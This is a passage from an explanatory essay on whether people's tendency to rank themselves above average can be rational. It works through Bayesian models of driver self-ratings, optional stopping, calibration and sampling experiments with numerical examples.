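### Comparing the drivers' answers with the limit

If Svenson's drivers reported their median beliefs, the Swedish answers are compatible with rationality. Up to 60% of rational drivers could then place themselves in the top 30%, and only 51% of the Swedes who rated their safety did. Benoît and Dubra find that the Swedish skill ratings are also compatible with rationality, but neither set of American ratings is.

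The American result on skill is the weaker of the two. 46% of participants placed themselves in the top 20%, where the limit is 40%. Benoît and Dubra point out that this is 6 percentage points too many, rather than the 26 suggested by comparing 46% with 20%. Svenson had 81 American participants, about 40 for each question. In a group that small, a true share of 40% will often be measured 8 points too high or too low, so the 6-point excess could easily be chance.

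On safety, 82.5% of the Americans placed themselves in the top 30%. That is 22.5 points over the limit and much harder to explain as chance. Benoît and colleagues call this figure a skill rating, but it must be the safety rating, because the median American skill rating in Svenson's study was only between 61% and 70%.

The replication has about 400 answers to each question in its original format, so it allows a more precise comparison. The table shows the share of drivers who placed themselves in each top group:

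| Group | Limit for median beliefs | Swedish safety, Svenson | American safety, Koppel and colleagues | American skill, Koppel and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top 10% | 20% | 5.7% | 18.2% | 12.8% |
| Top 20% | 40% | 22.8% | 46.5% | 34.5% |
| Top 30% | 60% | 51.4% | 70.7% | 60.7% |
| Top 40% | 80% | 65.7% | 86.0% | 76.7% |

The newer safety ratings exceed the limit in three of the four groups, and the 11-point excess in the top 30% is too large to be due to chance. The skill ratings are almost exactly at the limit, even though 91% of the drivers placed themselves above the median. So the American safety ratings are evidence of overplacement if people reported their median beliefs and the participants were typical of drivers in their states. People who answer online surveys might drive more safely than their neighbours, but the difference would have to be large to explain these figures.

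If drivers reported their average possible rank, even the Swedes placed themselves too high. Their safety ratings average about the 64th percentile, using the midpoint of each band, when they should average the 50th. We can't tell from Svenson's question which summary people used, and they may not have used any of them consistently.

Rankings within the limit may still be irrational. Some possible evidence could have led rational people to them, but that evidence may be implausible. For example, suppose almost nobody places herself in the bottom half, and the rest divide evenly between the top two quarters. These rankings are within the limit, but Benoît and Dubra prove that they couldn't come from a rational population if more skilled people tend to receive better news about themselves, as we would expect. A rational population can still produce some top-heavy rankings under that condition.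 In one case they construct, three quarters of people place themselves in the top half.

### Easy tasks and hard tasks

The better-than-average effect appears mostly on easy tasks. On hard ones, such as juggling or riding a unicycle, most people tend to rank themselves below average.

Rational updating can produce both patterns. Most people succeed at easy tasks, which is weak evidence of high ability, and fail at hard ones, which is weak evidence of low ability. If we reverse the driver example, so that people with high, medium and low skill succeed with probabilities of 4/5, 2/5 and 0, then 60% of people fail, and each of them should assign a probability of 5/9 to being in the bottom third.

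Moore and Healy have a different explanation, which extends their account of why people overestimate their scores on hard quizzes. A student knows even less about other people's scores than about her own, so a surprising quiz changes her estimate of her own score more than her estimate of theirs.

Suppose she expects everyone to get about five questions out of ten, but the quiz is easy and she feels she got nine. If she gives her expectation a weight of one fifth and the feeling four fifths, she estimates her own score at 8.2. Her experience also suggests that other people found the quiz easy, but it is weaker evidence about them. If she weights the two figures equally when estimating their average score, she gets 7 and concludes that she beat them by 1.2 questions. By the same reasoning, the student who put her own score at 1.8 after a hard quiz would put the others' average at 3 and think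 she had done worse than them.

This also explains why overestimation and overplacement can move in opposite directions. If the student really got nine on the easy quiz and other students did just as well, she has underestimated her score but ranked herself too high.

Moore and Healy's effect depends on the quiz being easier or harder than people expected. If the student had known that the average score would be nine, she would have started with an estimate of nine for everyone. But the drivers in Benoît and Dubra's example know the accident rates from the start. Real drivers have had years to discover that driving is fairly easy, so surprise is probably a better explanation of rankings after an unfamiliar quiz than of Svenson's results.

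### People who value different skills

*A Model of Positive Self-Image in Subjective Assessments* (Santos-Pinto and Sobel, 2005) drops the assumption, used so far, that everyone agrees on what makes a good driver. In its model, people disagree about which skills matter, work on the skills they value, and then judge everyone by their own standard.

Suppose 50 drivers judge driving entirely by parking and another 50 entirely by control on icy roads. Each practises only the skill she cares about, some for longer than others. Even the least practised driver in the parking group parks better than the 50 drivers who have never practised parking, so she can rank herself above half the population. The same is true of the other group and control on ice, so all 100 drivers can correctly place themselves in the top half by their own standards.

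Santos-Pinto and Sobel prove that the effect appears more generally when people choose which skills to develop. A driver's rank among people who share her standard is unbiased. Comparison with everyone else raises her rank, because they have put their effort into skills she considers less important. If everyone started with the same resources, each person would think herself the best. But the effect would usually disappear if people's skills were unrelated to their standards.

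The model predicts a larger effect when a task calls for more skills and when people's standards vary more. It could account for much of the disagreement over who is a good driver or teacher, but it can't explain why most people expect to score in the top half on a quiz with a fixed answer key.

### When everyone shares the same unknown

Benoît and Dubra assume that people know how ability is distributed in the population. In *Rational Confidence with Unknown Unknowns*, Swift (2023) considers people who don't know how much there is to learn, and claims that there is almost no limit on how many of them can think they are above average.

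In his example, a group of people look for papers on a new topic. There may be zero, one, two or three papers, and everyone initially thinks each number is equally likely. Each search has a 2/3 chance of finding another paper if there is one, and each person has time to read only two.

Suppose someone reads one paper and finds no more. By Bayes' rule, there is a 60% chance that only one exists. In that case, a third of the group will have found nothing, the average will be 2/3 of a paper, and she will be above average. Her best guess is therefore that she is above average. But if there are really two or three papers, a third of the group will read none, two ninths will read one and four ninths will read two, for an average of about 1.1. Everyone who read at least one paper, 67% of the group, will believe they are above average, but only 44% of the group will be.

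The people who read one paper reasoned correctly, but they are all wrong together because the number of papers is the same for everyone. Swift proves that, in such situations, any share of a rational population can believe they are above average. The gap between the share who believe this and the share who are right can be almost 100 percentage points. He concludes that such comparisons can't be evidence of irrationality. He suggests that most people think they are good drivers because there is more to driving than they realise, and that most think they are bad jugglers because there is less to juggling than they suppose.

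That conclusion is too strong for rankings like Svenson's. In Swift's example, "average" is the mean number of papers, not the median. He acknowledges that people in his basic model would guess their own percentiles correctly, apart from ties, because everyone learns the material in the same order and so knows how many people have learned less. He gets inaccurate guesses only by relying on how ties are counted or by supposing that people's stopping points depend on how much there is to learn.

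Shared errors should also balance out over many topics, as they should in Dorst's model of misleading evidence. If the prior is correct, people who read one paper will be above average 60% of the time across all the topics they study. Swift's argument gives a good reason to distrust a ranking on a single skill, but it can't explain why people would rank themselves too high on a large and representative set of skills.

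### How much depends on a shared, correct prior

Benoît and Dubra assume that everyone knows the true distribution of skill, which makes their main result harder to prove. If drivers could start with an exaggerated opinion of themselves, it would be easy to explain why most of them rank themselves above the median. So a majority can rationally rank itself above the median even if not everyone has a correct prior.

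The limits hold only if people's starting beliefs match the true share of each skill level. Suppose the 150 drivers start by giving themselves a 1/2 chance of high skill and a 1/4 chance of each of the other two skill levels. For drivers who then have no accidents, Bayes' rule raises the probability of high skill to 5/7, or 71%. Only 56% of them actually have high skill, so they are miscalibrated by about 16 points. Across all 150 drivers, the average probability of high skill is 43%, although the true share is 33%. The drivers fail the test even though they interpreted their accident records correctly.

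*Modeling the Dunning-Kruger Effect* (Jansen, Rafferty and Griffiths, 2018) finds a similar dependence when people estimate their own test scores. With the same method of updating, its Bayesian model makes most people overestimate their scores if the average prior belief about ability is raised, and underestimate them if it is lowered. In the paper's experiment, 226 people attempted 20 logical reasoning problems. They got 9.4 right on average but thought they had got 8.1, and the model fitted best with a prior slightly on the low side.

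People can also disagree about how much to trust a source. *Overconfidence by Bayesian Rational Agents* shows that people with differing priors tend to give too much weight to information whose precision they overestimate, and too little to information whose precision they underestimate. As a result, they tend to be too sure of their final estimates, and this can get worse as they gather more data. Differing priors can therefore lead to overprecision as well as overplacement.

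Moore and Healy's students and Swift's readers can have a correct prior and still be wrong as a group, because one quiz or one topic is a single draw from that prior. Santos-Pinto and Sobel's model doesn't require people to have a prior about their own ability, because they can know their skills perfectly and still disagree about who is best.

If survey results exceed Benoît and Dubra's limit, the cause might be a wrong prior, a misreading of the evidence, dishonest answers or a question that people interpreted differently. Whether a wrong prior counts as irrational depends on what a person had the chance to learn. A new driver may have good reasons for her optimism, but someone who has had accidents for 20 years and still expects to be in the top third is probably ignoring that evidence.

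## How rational stopping can leave most of a population confident

The drivers in Benoît and Dubra's example each have one accident record and no way of getting more evidence. People can often choose how much to find out about themselves, for example by taking another practice test, entering another race or asking another colleague for an opinion. If they are more willing to stop after good news than after bad news, most of them can end up with a high opinion of themselves even though nobody has misread the evidence.

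### When more evidence is worth its cost

A rational person stops searching when she no longer expects further evidence to be worth the time, effort or money needed to get it. If she only wants to get the answer right, further evidence benefits her only when it might change her answer.

Suppose the student from the canal example is 80% sure of "Panama", and a right answer wins $100. She could ask a second friend, who is right 70% of the time and makes up his mind independently of the first. If he agrees, her confidence rises to 90%. If he says "Suez", it falls to

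(0.8 × 0.3) / (0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.7) = 0.63

She would answer "Panama" in either case, so her chance of winning stays at 80% and his opinion is worth nothing to her.

Two such friends could still be worth asking. There is a 17% chance that both say "Suez", in which case her confidence in Panama falls to 42% and she should switch, raising her chance of winning to 58%. Asking both friends therefore lifts her overall chance of winning from 80% to 82.6%, so their two opinions together are worth $2.60.

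If the first friend agrees with her, she can stop, so there is only a 38% chance that she will ask the second. On average she asks 1.38 friends, and the plan is worthwhile if each one costs her less than about $1.88 in time and trouble. If she considered only the value of asking one friend, she would ask no one, even when the plan is worthwhile.

The full rule compares stopping now with the best plan for continuing. Let S(p) be the payoff she expects if she acts on her present belief p, let c be the cost of one more piece of evidence, and let p′ be her belief after she has seen it. The value of her position is

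V(p) = max{ S(p), E[V(p′)] − c }

She stops when the first term is at least as large as the second. V appears on both sides because she can choose again whether to go on after the next piece of evidence.

### Testing one's own ability

In Zabojnik's *A model of rational bias in self-assessments* (2004), people can learn about their abilities only by giving up time they could have spent producing something. They keep testing themselves until their self-assessment is favourable enough, then stop. A disproportionately large share of the population therefore ends up with a high opinion of its abilities.

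*Ego Utility, Overconfidence, and Task Choice* (Köszegi, 2006) describes Zabojnik's model as one in which the cost of learning depends on a person's type. That could give confident people a reason to stop testing their ability sooner. If more able people produce more, then someone who thinks she is more able expects to give up more output by spending another day on tests.

In a simple example, nobody in a group of 300 knows who is in the top half for some ability. Each person can take as many tests as she likes. Someone in the top half passes each test with probability 2/3, and someone in the bottom half with probability 1/3. Each pass therefore doubles a person's odds of being in the top half, and each failure halves them. Her probability of being in the top half starts at 1/2, so one pass raises it to 2/3, while three failures in a row lower it to 1/3, then 1/5, then 1/9. Everyone stops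 taking tests when this probability reaches either 2/3 or 1/9.

As with the drivers, these people's beliefs must average the true share, here 1/2, however many tests they take. If x is the share of people who stop at 2/3, then

x × 2/3 + (1 − x) × 1/9 = 1/2

so x is 70%. The expected numbers are:

| | Stop at 2/3 | Stop at 1/9 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top half | 140 | 10 | 150 |
| Bottom half | 70 | 80 | 150 |
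| Total | 210 | 90 | 300 |

So 210 of the 300 people think they are probably in the top half. They claimed a probability of 2/3, and 140 of them, or two thirds, are right. The 90 pessimists are calibrated too, since 10 of them, or one in nine, are in the top half.

The confident people have also done less testing, averaging about two tests compared with 4.6 for the pessimistic group. Of the 210 confident people, 150 passed their first test and stopped immediately. They reached their stopping point sooner than the pessimistic people, who each needed three more failures than passes. An observer who saw only the number of tests might mistake this for carelessness.

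### Why the stopping points might be unequal

The 70% figure depends on people stopping at the top after a single pass but at the bottom only after a run of failures. Unequal stakes can justify this difference, which would otherwise be suspicious.

Suppose each person is deciding whether to take a new job that pays $3,000 more than her present one if she is in the top half and $1,000 less if she isn't. The job is worth taking if she thinks her chance of being in the top half is above 1/4. Each test costs her $55, a morning's earnings.

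At a belief of 1/2, she could take the job immediately and expect to gain $1,000. One failed test would lower her belief to 1/3, which is still above 1/4, so it would take two failures to change her mind. If she tests until her belief reaches 2/3 or 1/9, she has a 70% chance of taking the job with an expected gain of $1,667, and she spends an average of $154 on tests. After test costs, her expected gain is about $1,013, slightly more than if she took the job untested.

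She should stop once she reaches 2/3, because taking the job is then worth $1,667, while running another test and following the best plan afterwards is worth $1,617. She should also stop at 1/9, where testing again would lose her about $6 on average. These two stopping points are the best ones for any cost between about $52 and $59 a test.

In *Are We All Better Drivers Than Average?*, Brocas and Carrillo find the same tendency more generally. When learning is costly, people collect information in a way that favours the action with the highest possible benefit, even if that action also carries the largest possible loss.

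Different stakes can just as easily leave most people unconfident. If the job paid $1,000 more to someone in the top half and $3,000 less to everyone else, the best stopping points would be 1/3 and 8/9, and only 30% of people would finish confident. If the stopping points were equally far from 1/2, half would. The cost of testing explains why people stop before they are certain, but not why most of them stop at a flattering belief.

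Benoît and Dubra's limit still applies. Even if people refused to accept bad news until they were certain of it, no more than 75% could finish with 2/3 confidence.

### Stopping to protect a good opinion of oneself

The people in Köszegi's model have a reason to stop looking for evidence about their ability even when tests cost nothing, because they enjoy thinking well of themselves. In his main example, someone is choosing between a salaried job in a record shop and opening her own. She gets pleasure, which he calls *ego utility*, from believing that she is good enough to run the business. Because she has to follow Bayes' rule, she can't simply decide to believe this, but she can decide when to stop looking at the evidence.

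In a simplified version, the shop would earn her $10,000 if she is good enough and lose her $10,000 if she isn't, while the job would leave her neither richer nor poorer. She can find out for free whether she is good enough. Suppose believing she is probably good enough is worth w dollars to her.

If she is 40% sure of herself, she would take the job and get no ego utility. Finding out gives her a 40% chance of both the profits and the pleasure, worth $4,000 + 0.4w, and cannot leave her worse off.

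At 60%, if she opens the shop without finding out, she expects $2,000 and keeps the pleasure, which is worth $2,000 + w in total. If she finds out, she expects $6,000 + 0.6w, because there is a 40% chance that she will have to take the job and think less of herself. She prefers not to know if w is more than $10,000.

In Köszegi's full model, ability varies continuously and people can collect any number of free but imperfect signals, one at a time. He proves that someone who doesn't currently think she is good enough always looks at the next signal. Someone who does think so may stop before learning the truth. Everyone who ends up pessimistic has therefore learned her ability exactly and is right to be pessimistic. Some of the optimists would fail, so more people believe they should open a shop than actually should.

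Köszegi calls this overconfidence, but every person's confidence can still fit her evidence. People's estimates of their own ability are still correct on average. The bias appears when they turn those estimates into a yes-or-no answer about whether they are good enough, much as it did when the accident-free drivers compared themselves with the median.

That result depends on correct priors. Köszegi notes that if people's priors are right on average but vary from person to person, those who start too low keep searching and correct themselves, while those who start too high tend to stop. Even the group's average probability then ends up too high.

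In the cost-based job example, too, people with a good opinion of themselves should stop sooner, so that pattern can't tell us which motive they have. Their response to an offer of free, relevant information is more revealing. Someone who cares only about making the right decision has no reason to turn it down, but Köszegi's optimist sometimes will. He cites experiments by other researchers in which people given false negative feedback about themselves showed more interest in further information than those given false positive feedback. Burks, Carpenter and colleagues (2010) later tested whether concern for self-image makes people with a poor opinion of their ability more willing to learn about it than people with a good one.

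People with ego utility may also state more confidence than their actions suggest. Running a business reveals more about someone's business skill than working for a salary does, so a person who thinks she would succeed may keep her job to avoid finding out that she is wrong. Köszegi proves that as ego utility becomes overwhelmingly important, the chance that a person tries the ambitious option falls towards zero, even though average confidence rises. A researcher who judged confidence by how many people start businesses would therefore underestimate it.

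### Learning while trying to get good outcomes

Tests and signals are useful only for the information they provide. But people learn much of what they know by doing things they hope to enjoy or profit from, and a low opinion can lead them to stop, which also ends their search for evidence.

Le Mens and Denrell (2011), in *Rational Learning and Information Sampling*, call this kind of search "interested". They prove that systematic errors can arise even when people know how their sample came about, process it perfectly and choose rationally what to sample. Earlier researchers had explained several judgment biases by supposing that people see a biased sample of information and are too naive to correct for it.

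Suppose half of all new restaurants are good. A good restaurant serves a good meal two times in three, and a bad one serves a good meal one time in three. A diner has a regular place that she would rather go to once her belief that the new restaurant is good falls to 1/3. Until then, she keeps eating at the new one. A bad first meal is enough to send her back to her regular place, but good meals keep her returning, and if she returns indefinitely she will eventually become certain that the restaurant is good. If x is the share of new restaurants she keeps going to,

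x × 1 + (1 − x) × 1/3 = 1/2

so x is only 25%. She gives up on three quarters of new restaurants, and a third of those are good. Her confidence is accurate, because she gave each of them a 1/3 chance. Yet she ends up with an unfavourable view of most restaurants, because bad impressions stop her from collecting the evidence that would correct them.

If her friends keep telling her about their meals at restaurants she has stopped visiting, she will eventually learn the truth about those restaurants too. She will end up favouring half of the places her friends visit but only a quarter of the others. Le Mens and Denrell argue that such differences in available information could lead even rational people to prefer popular alternatives and favour members of their own group.

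The same process can make people pessimistic about their abilities. Someone who loses her first few games of chess may reasonably quit and never discover that she would have been good at it. If she wins, she keeps playing and finds out how good she is. People who learn by playing should therefore tend to stop after bad results, which is the opposite of what Köszegi predicts for people who seek information about themselves to feel good. To predict whether stopping will leave people confident or pessimistic, a researcher needs to know why they are gathering evidence and whether they can get it without taking part.

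### Misplaced confidence without stopping

In *Rationally misplaced confidence*, Lemoine (2024) shows that average confidence can stay wrong for a long time even if everyone keeps learning. In his model, a person's results depend on her effort multiplied by her ability, plus luck. Effort is more productive for able people, so those who think they are able try harder. How hard they try affects how much they learn from the result.

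Suppose two runners both have an ability of 20 on some scale. One was lucky in her first race and now estimates her ability at 22, while the other was unlucky and estimates hers at 18. If luck matters equally at any level of effort, the runner who tries harder gets a clearer signal of her ability. If the more confident runner tries harder in the next race, she might move halfway towards the truth, to 21, while her rival moves only a quarter of the way, to 18.5. Their average estimate would then fall from 20, which was correct, to 19.75.

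If extra effort instead makes results depend much more on luck, the confident runner learns less from her races than the other runner does. Excessive confidence then lasts longer than excessive doubt, so the average estimate becomes too high.

These errors fade slowly. Lemoine simulated a million people who all had an ability of 20 and initially estimated it at 20, but were unsure of the estimate. When luck didn't depend on effort, they became underconfident on average. Their average underconfidence peaked in the fourth period and was still 78% of that peak in the tenth period and 12% in the hundredth.

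But the simulated people all have exactly the same ability, though they are unsure what it is. In the basic version of Lemoine's model, the average error disappears when people's initial uncertainty matches the real spread of ability, because two opposing effects cancel out. Where effort makes results more informative, people correct lucky results faster than unlucky ones, which lowers the average estimate. But talented people who started with too low an estimate get good news, try harder and learn quickly, while untalented people learn slowly that they are untalented, and this difference in speed raises the average.

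Lemoine calls this a "knife-edge case" because any mismatch upsets the balance. Benoît and Dubra use the same assumption to define a rational population. Lemoine's model therefore shows that Bayesian learning can preserve or create errors when people have sensible but mismatched priors. It does not show that a population that is rational in their sense becomes wrong on average.

Nobody in the model decides to stop, so it predicts who changes her mind fastest. Lemoine suggests that it might help explain why long-haul truckers in one study overestimated how many miles they would drive in the coming week and were slow to correct themselves. That explanation requires that working harder made their mileage more variable, and the study didn't measure effort.

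### Why a long search can end in lower confidence

In the job example, people use the same stopping points however many tests they have taken, because the job's payoffs depend only on which half they are in. But if they are also unsure how much the answer matters, a long search can be a reason to give up.

Suppose someone is choosing between two apartments. With probability 1/2, they are equally good. Otherwise, one is worth $1,000 more to her than the other, but she doesn't know which. She can pay former tenants for reports. If one apartment is better, each report favours it with probability 2/3, and if they are equally good, each report is equally likely to favour either.

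At the start, one report is worth about $83, because it raises her chance of choosing the better apartment, if there is one, from 1/2 to 2/3. Now suppose she has read 40 reports and they are split 20 to 20. An even split is more likely if the apartments are equally good, and the chance that they differ has fallen from 50% to

1 / (1 + (9/8)²⁰) ≈ 9%

One more report is now worth only $14. If reports cost $20 each, it made sense for her to start searching rather than choose at even odds, and it makes sense to stop now, even though she still has no idea which apartment is better.

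If she had known from the start that one apartment was $1,000 better, but not which one, the 40 reports would have left her as uncertain as when she began, so if the search was worth beginning, it would still be worth continuing.

Fudenberg, Strack and Strzalecki (2015), in *Stochastic Choice and Optimal Sequential Sampling*, prove both results for a person who pays a constant cost per unit of time while evidence about two options arrives continuously. If she knows how much the options differ in value, the confidence at which she stops never changes. If she has to learn the size of the difference as well, she stops when her estimate of it reaches a threshold that falls towards zero. After a long search, the threshold is approximately

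k(t) ≈ 1 / (2cα² (1/σ² + t/α²)²)

where c is the cost per unit of time, t is the time she has already spent, α measures how noisy the evidence is, and σ² is her initial uncertainty about the value of each option. A higher cost lowers the threshold, and so does more time spent searching.

If an experimenter interrupts people at arbitrary moments, those given more time should choose better because they have seen more evidence. When people decide for themselves when to stop, slower choices can be less accurate. Clear evidence lets people choose quickly and accurately, so the slow decisions are mostly the close ones. Fudenberg and colleagues prove that, if people's priors are correct, their slower choices are less accurate on average. They also cite an experiment in which people took longer, on average, when they chose the item they would usually have rejected.

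A person who ends a long search at 55% confidence is still calibrated, because she knows she is only 55% sure. Similarly, someone who tests her own ability and keeps getting mixed results is probably close to the median. It may matter little which side she is on, so she can stop without a firm opinion. Among people with similar priors and search costs, those who stop late should therefore be less sure of their rank than those who stop early. Comparing people with very different search costs could hide this pattern, because someone with plenty of time will search longer and also choose more accurately.

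A researcher who doesn't know those costs can conclude very little from when people stop. In a version of the model with a limited number of possible stopping times, Fudenberg and colleagues prove that any finite pattern of thresholds, whether rising, falling or constant, is optimal for some pattern of search costs over time. Someone who seems to give up too early might have found each minute of searching more tedious than the last.

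## When stopping leaves confidence accurate and when it distorts it

In the examples so far, people stopped searching at very different points and were still right as often as they expected to be. This holds for any numbers and any stopping rule that relies only on evidence the person has already taken into account, and the proof takes a few lines.

### Why the stopping rule drops out

Let H be the claim in question, such as "I am in the top half", and let s be the full record of what someone has seen when she stops, such as "fail, pass, pass". Her confidence at that point is the correct posterior, P(H | s). Some of the records that end a search leave her at confidence c, and for each of these

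P(H and s) = P(s) × P(H | s) = c × P(s)

A search can end only once, so we can add up these probabilities without counting anything twice. Over all the records that end a search at confidence c,

P(H and she stops at c) = c × P(she stops at c)

Dividing both sides by the probability that she stops at c gives

P(H | she stops at c) = c

So in the long run, 80% of the claims on which people stop at 80% confidence are true.

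The result is the same if we count only records of one length. Of the 300 people who tested themselves, 150 stopped at 2/3 confidence after one test, and 100 of those were in the top half. About 33 stopped at 2/3 confidence after three tests, and about 22 of those were in the top half. So people who stop early should be no more or less overconfident than people who stop late.

Hendriksen, de Heide and Grünwald (2020), in *Optional Stopping with Bayes Factors*, distinguish this result from a simpler one that statisticians have discussed since the 1940s. The simpler result is that two people who have seen the same evidence should have the same posterior, even if they had different plans for when to stop. Anyone who knows the whole record and the stopping rule can work out that the search ended there, so they gain no information from learning that it did.

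People's confidence can stay accurate even if they search until it reaches the level they want. Suppose everyone in the group keeps taking tests until they are 2/3 confident of being in the top half. All 150 people in the top half get there eventually. Someone in the bottom half has only an even chance of ever getting there, because she tends to fail more tests than she passes, so about 75 of them succeed and the other 75 go on taking tests forever. Of the 225 people who finish, 150 are right, which is again two thirds.

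### What the proof takes for granted

The proof assumes that people report their confidence truthfully and that this confidence is the correct posterior, which requires a correct prior and a correct reading of the evidence. Hendriksen and colleagues add that the prior must not depend on when the search stops. Some standard priors in statistics violate this condition because researchers adjust them to the design of the experiment.

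The decision to stop must also depend only on evidence the person has taken into account. Suppose a coach already knows who is in the bottom half. He sends those people home as soon as they are 2/3 confident of being in the top half, so that they leave in good spirits, and keeps everyone else testing until they reach 4/5. Everyone who leaves at 2/3 is in the bottom half, although each has drawn a reasonable conclusion from her test results. If they knew the coach's policy, they would treat being sent home as evidence that they were in the bottom half.

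Stopping for an irrelevant reason does not distort confidence. People who quit because they are hungry will still be calibrated if hunger has nothing to do with their ability. The same is true of people who stop at a deadline set in advance.

Finally, the researcher has to see all the finished cases or a fair sample of them. Suppose an employer gives the 210 people who stopped at 2/3 one more test and hires everyone who passes. About 93 people fail, half of them from the top half of the group. A researcher who surveyed only the people who failed would find that they had earlier stated 67% confidence but were right 50% of the time. Sorting answers by a difficulty that people couldn't perceive creates a similar illusion of miscalibration.

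### Rouder's simulations

Some psychologists have doubted that Bayesian conclusions remain valid under *optional stopping*, the practice of using the results so far to decide whether to collect more data. Rouder (2014), in *Optional stopping*, answered them with a simulation. In it, a researcher compares two equally likely hypotheses, that an effect is zero and that it is 0.4 standard deviations, and calculates the odds between them after each experiment.

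Rouder first simulated 20,000 experiments under each hypothesis, with ten observations per experiment. He then picked out those with odds of about 3.5 to 1 in favour of no effect. Of these, 3,072 came from the "no effect" group and 858 from the other, a ratio of 3.6 to 1, so those odds were accurate.

In the next version, each experiment continued until the odds reached 10 to 1 either way or the researcher had 25 observations. About 58% of the experiments reached 10 to 1. The results clustered around those odds, so their distribution looked very different from the earlier one. But at every level, the researcher's odds still matched the true odds to within simulation error.

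Her posterior odds were still accurate even when she stopped for a reason that statisticians usually condemn. In another simulation, she stopped as soon as an ordinary significance test gave a p-value below .05. When there is no effect, that should happen only 5% of the time, but it happened about 11.5% of the time because she kept checking.

The critics were right that stopping changes how often people reach a given conclusion. In the example of people testing their own ability, someone in the bottom half who takes a single test has a 33% chance of passing and ending up 2/3 confident that she is in the top half. If she can keep testing until her confidence reaches 2/3 or 1/9, her chance of ending at 2/3 rises to 47%. But the chance also rises for someone in the top half, from 67% to 93%. Confident people from the top half still outnumber those from the bottom half by two to one, so a confident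 person is right as often as before.

A researcher who follows only people of low ability will therefore find that optional stopping makes more of them overrate themselves. This isn't evidence of miscalibration, because these people don't know whether their ability is low. To test calibration, she needs to count how many of all the people who claimed 2/3 confidence were right.

### A wrong prior does more damage when people stop early

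Rouder's researcher has an unusual advantage because her data come from exactly the hypotheses she is considering, in the proportions she expects. Hendriksen and colleagues point out that calibration in this sense is an average over the prior. Such calibration means less when a researcher chooses her prior for convenience and doesn't fully believe it.

Two of them had earlier varied Rouder's simulation to show this. In theirs, a researcher tests whether a new fertiliser changes the height of wheat, and her prior allows for a wide range of effects, including enormous ones. Her odds were accurate with or without optional stopping when the simulated effects came from that prior. When every real effect had the same modest size, her odds were slightly off with a fixed sample of ten and much further off when she stopped at 10 to 1. They tended to be too high when she stopped early.

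A simpler calculation shows why early stopping makes the problem worse. Suppose a researcher starts at even odds between an effect and no effect. She thinks an effect could be in either direction, and gives its size a bell-shaped prior with a standard deviation of one. In fact, every real effect is 0.3, and single measurements vary around the true value with a standard deviation of one.

Her prior makes her too confident when she stops early and too cautious when she stops late. If her first two measurements average 2.07, her odds in favour of an effect reach 10 to 1 and she stops. The correct odds are only about 3 to 1, because most of the 2.07 is luck. Her prior allows for effects of about that size, so she takes the measurements as a sign of one. If she reaches 10 to 1 after 25 measurements instead, their average is 0.57 and the correct odds are about 24 to 1.

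Hendriksen and colleagues prove that there are exceptions. For certain unknown quantities, such as how widely measurements vary, a suitable prior keeps people calibrated whatever the true value is, but only if the stopping rule doesn't depend on the unit of measurement. The result holds for a researcher who stops when the evidence favours an effect by 20 to 1, but not for one who stops when the squares of her measurements add up to 20, because that sum depends on the unit.

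Stopping can therefore contribute to overconfidence without being the original cause. The proof implies that calibration should be equally good at every length of search, so if early stoppers are overconfident and late stoppers aren't, researchers should suspect an inaccurate prior, among other possible causes.

### Misreading the evidence

If people misread their evidence, a calibration test can reveal the mistake even when their self-rankings hardly change.

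Suppose each test the 300 people take of their ability is right only 60% of the time, but everyone still believes it is right two times in three. They still double their odds of being in the top half after a pass and halve them after a failure, when they should multiply or divide by 1.5. They also still stop when they think that chance is 2/3 or 1/9.

A person who stops at 2/3 has passed one more test than she has failed, so her correct odds are 1.5 to 1, or 60%. A person who stops at 1/9 has failed three more tests than she has passed. Her correct odds are

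(2/3)³ = 8/27

which is a probability of 23%. The table compares the two cases:

| | Tests right 2/3 of the time | Tests right 60% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Share of people who stop at 2/3 | 70% | 73% |
| Share of those who are in the top half | 67% | 60% |
| Share of people who stop at 1/9 | 30% | 27% |
| Share of those who are in the top half | 11% | 23% |
| Average stated probability | 50% | 52% |

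The confident people are overconfident by almost 7 percentage points, and the pessimists underrate their chances by 12. Both errors are overprecision, because both groups treat the tests as more informative than they are.

The mistake barely shows in the rankings. With weaker tests, about 88 people from the bottom half finish confident instead of 70, but about 132 from the top half do instead of 140, so the total share rises only from 70% to about 73%. In a group of 300, chance alone would often move the share by 3 points. A researcher also wouldn't usually know the stopping points, so she would have no reason to expect 70%.

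Benoît and Dubra's limit wouldn't reveal this group's overconfidence either, because up to 75% of a rational population can claim a 2/3 chance of being in the top half, and only 73% of this group do. The group's average stated probability is less than 2 points above the 50% that a rational population would average. But with about a thousand participants, a calibration test would clearly show that people who say 67% are right only 60% of the time.

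### Forgetting why a sample ended

People can also read each piece of evidence correctly and then summarise it badly. Suppose a parent wants to know whether each of a teacher's 100 students knows more than half the answers to a test. The parent questions each student until the student has given two right answers or two wrong ones. Every student gets 70% of questions right.

On average, 49 students answer their first two questions correctly and 9 get both wrong. The other 42 need a third question. About 29 of those end with two right answers out of three, and about 13 end with one. If the parent now averages the students' percentages to judge the teacher, she gets

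0.49 × 100% + 0.09 × 0% + 0.294 × 67% + 0.126 × 33% ≈ 73%

If she pools all the answers, she gets the correct figure of 70%. Averaging the students' percentages gives too high a figure because she stopped soonest with the students whose results were most extreme, and gave their short samples the same weight as the longer ones. For a teacher whose students get 30% right, averaging the percentages gives 27%.

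In *The distorting effect of deciding to stop sampling*, Coenen and Gureckis tested whether people create samples like these and whether the samples mislead them. In their first experiment, 276 people could turn over up to 24 cards from each of 50 decks of red and blue cards. Each card they turned over took 5 cents off a possible $2 bonus. One group said which colour was more common, and the other estimated the proportion of each colour.

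People who only had to choose a colour took fewer cards than people who had to estimate the proportion. They tended to stop when the first few cards matched and to continue when the colours were mixed, so many of their samples contained a single colour. The estimation group showed no clear tendency to stop at particular mixtures. These results fit the model of optimal stopping that Coenen and Gureckis had worked out beforehand, except that the model also predicted some slightly earlier stopping in the estimation group.

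A one-colour sample isn't misleading if people allow for its size. Someone who initially thinks every mixture equally likely should estimate that a deck is 75% red after seeing two red cards, not 100%. The second experiment tested whether people make this allowance when they combine samples. In it, 58 people sampled the test answers of 100 students. Half the students had a teacher whose students averaged 70%, and the other half had one whose students averaged 30%. Participants then estimated the average for each teacher's students.

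As expected, the people who only had to decide whether each student was mostly right or mostly wrong ended up with samples whose averages were too extreme. Their judgments of the teachers leaned in the same direction, but the effect wasn't statistically significant (p = 0.11). Coenen and Gureckis thought the experiment might have been too small or too noisy to detect it. *The distorting effects of deciding to stop sampling information* (Coenen and Gureckis, 2021), a later paper that remained a preprint, reports that people are biased in this way. The evidence that people create lopsided samples is therefore stronger than the evidence that those samples mislead them.

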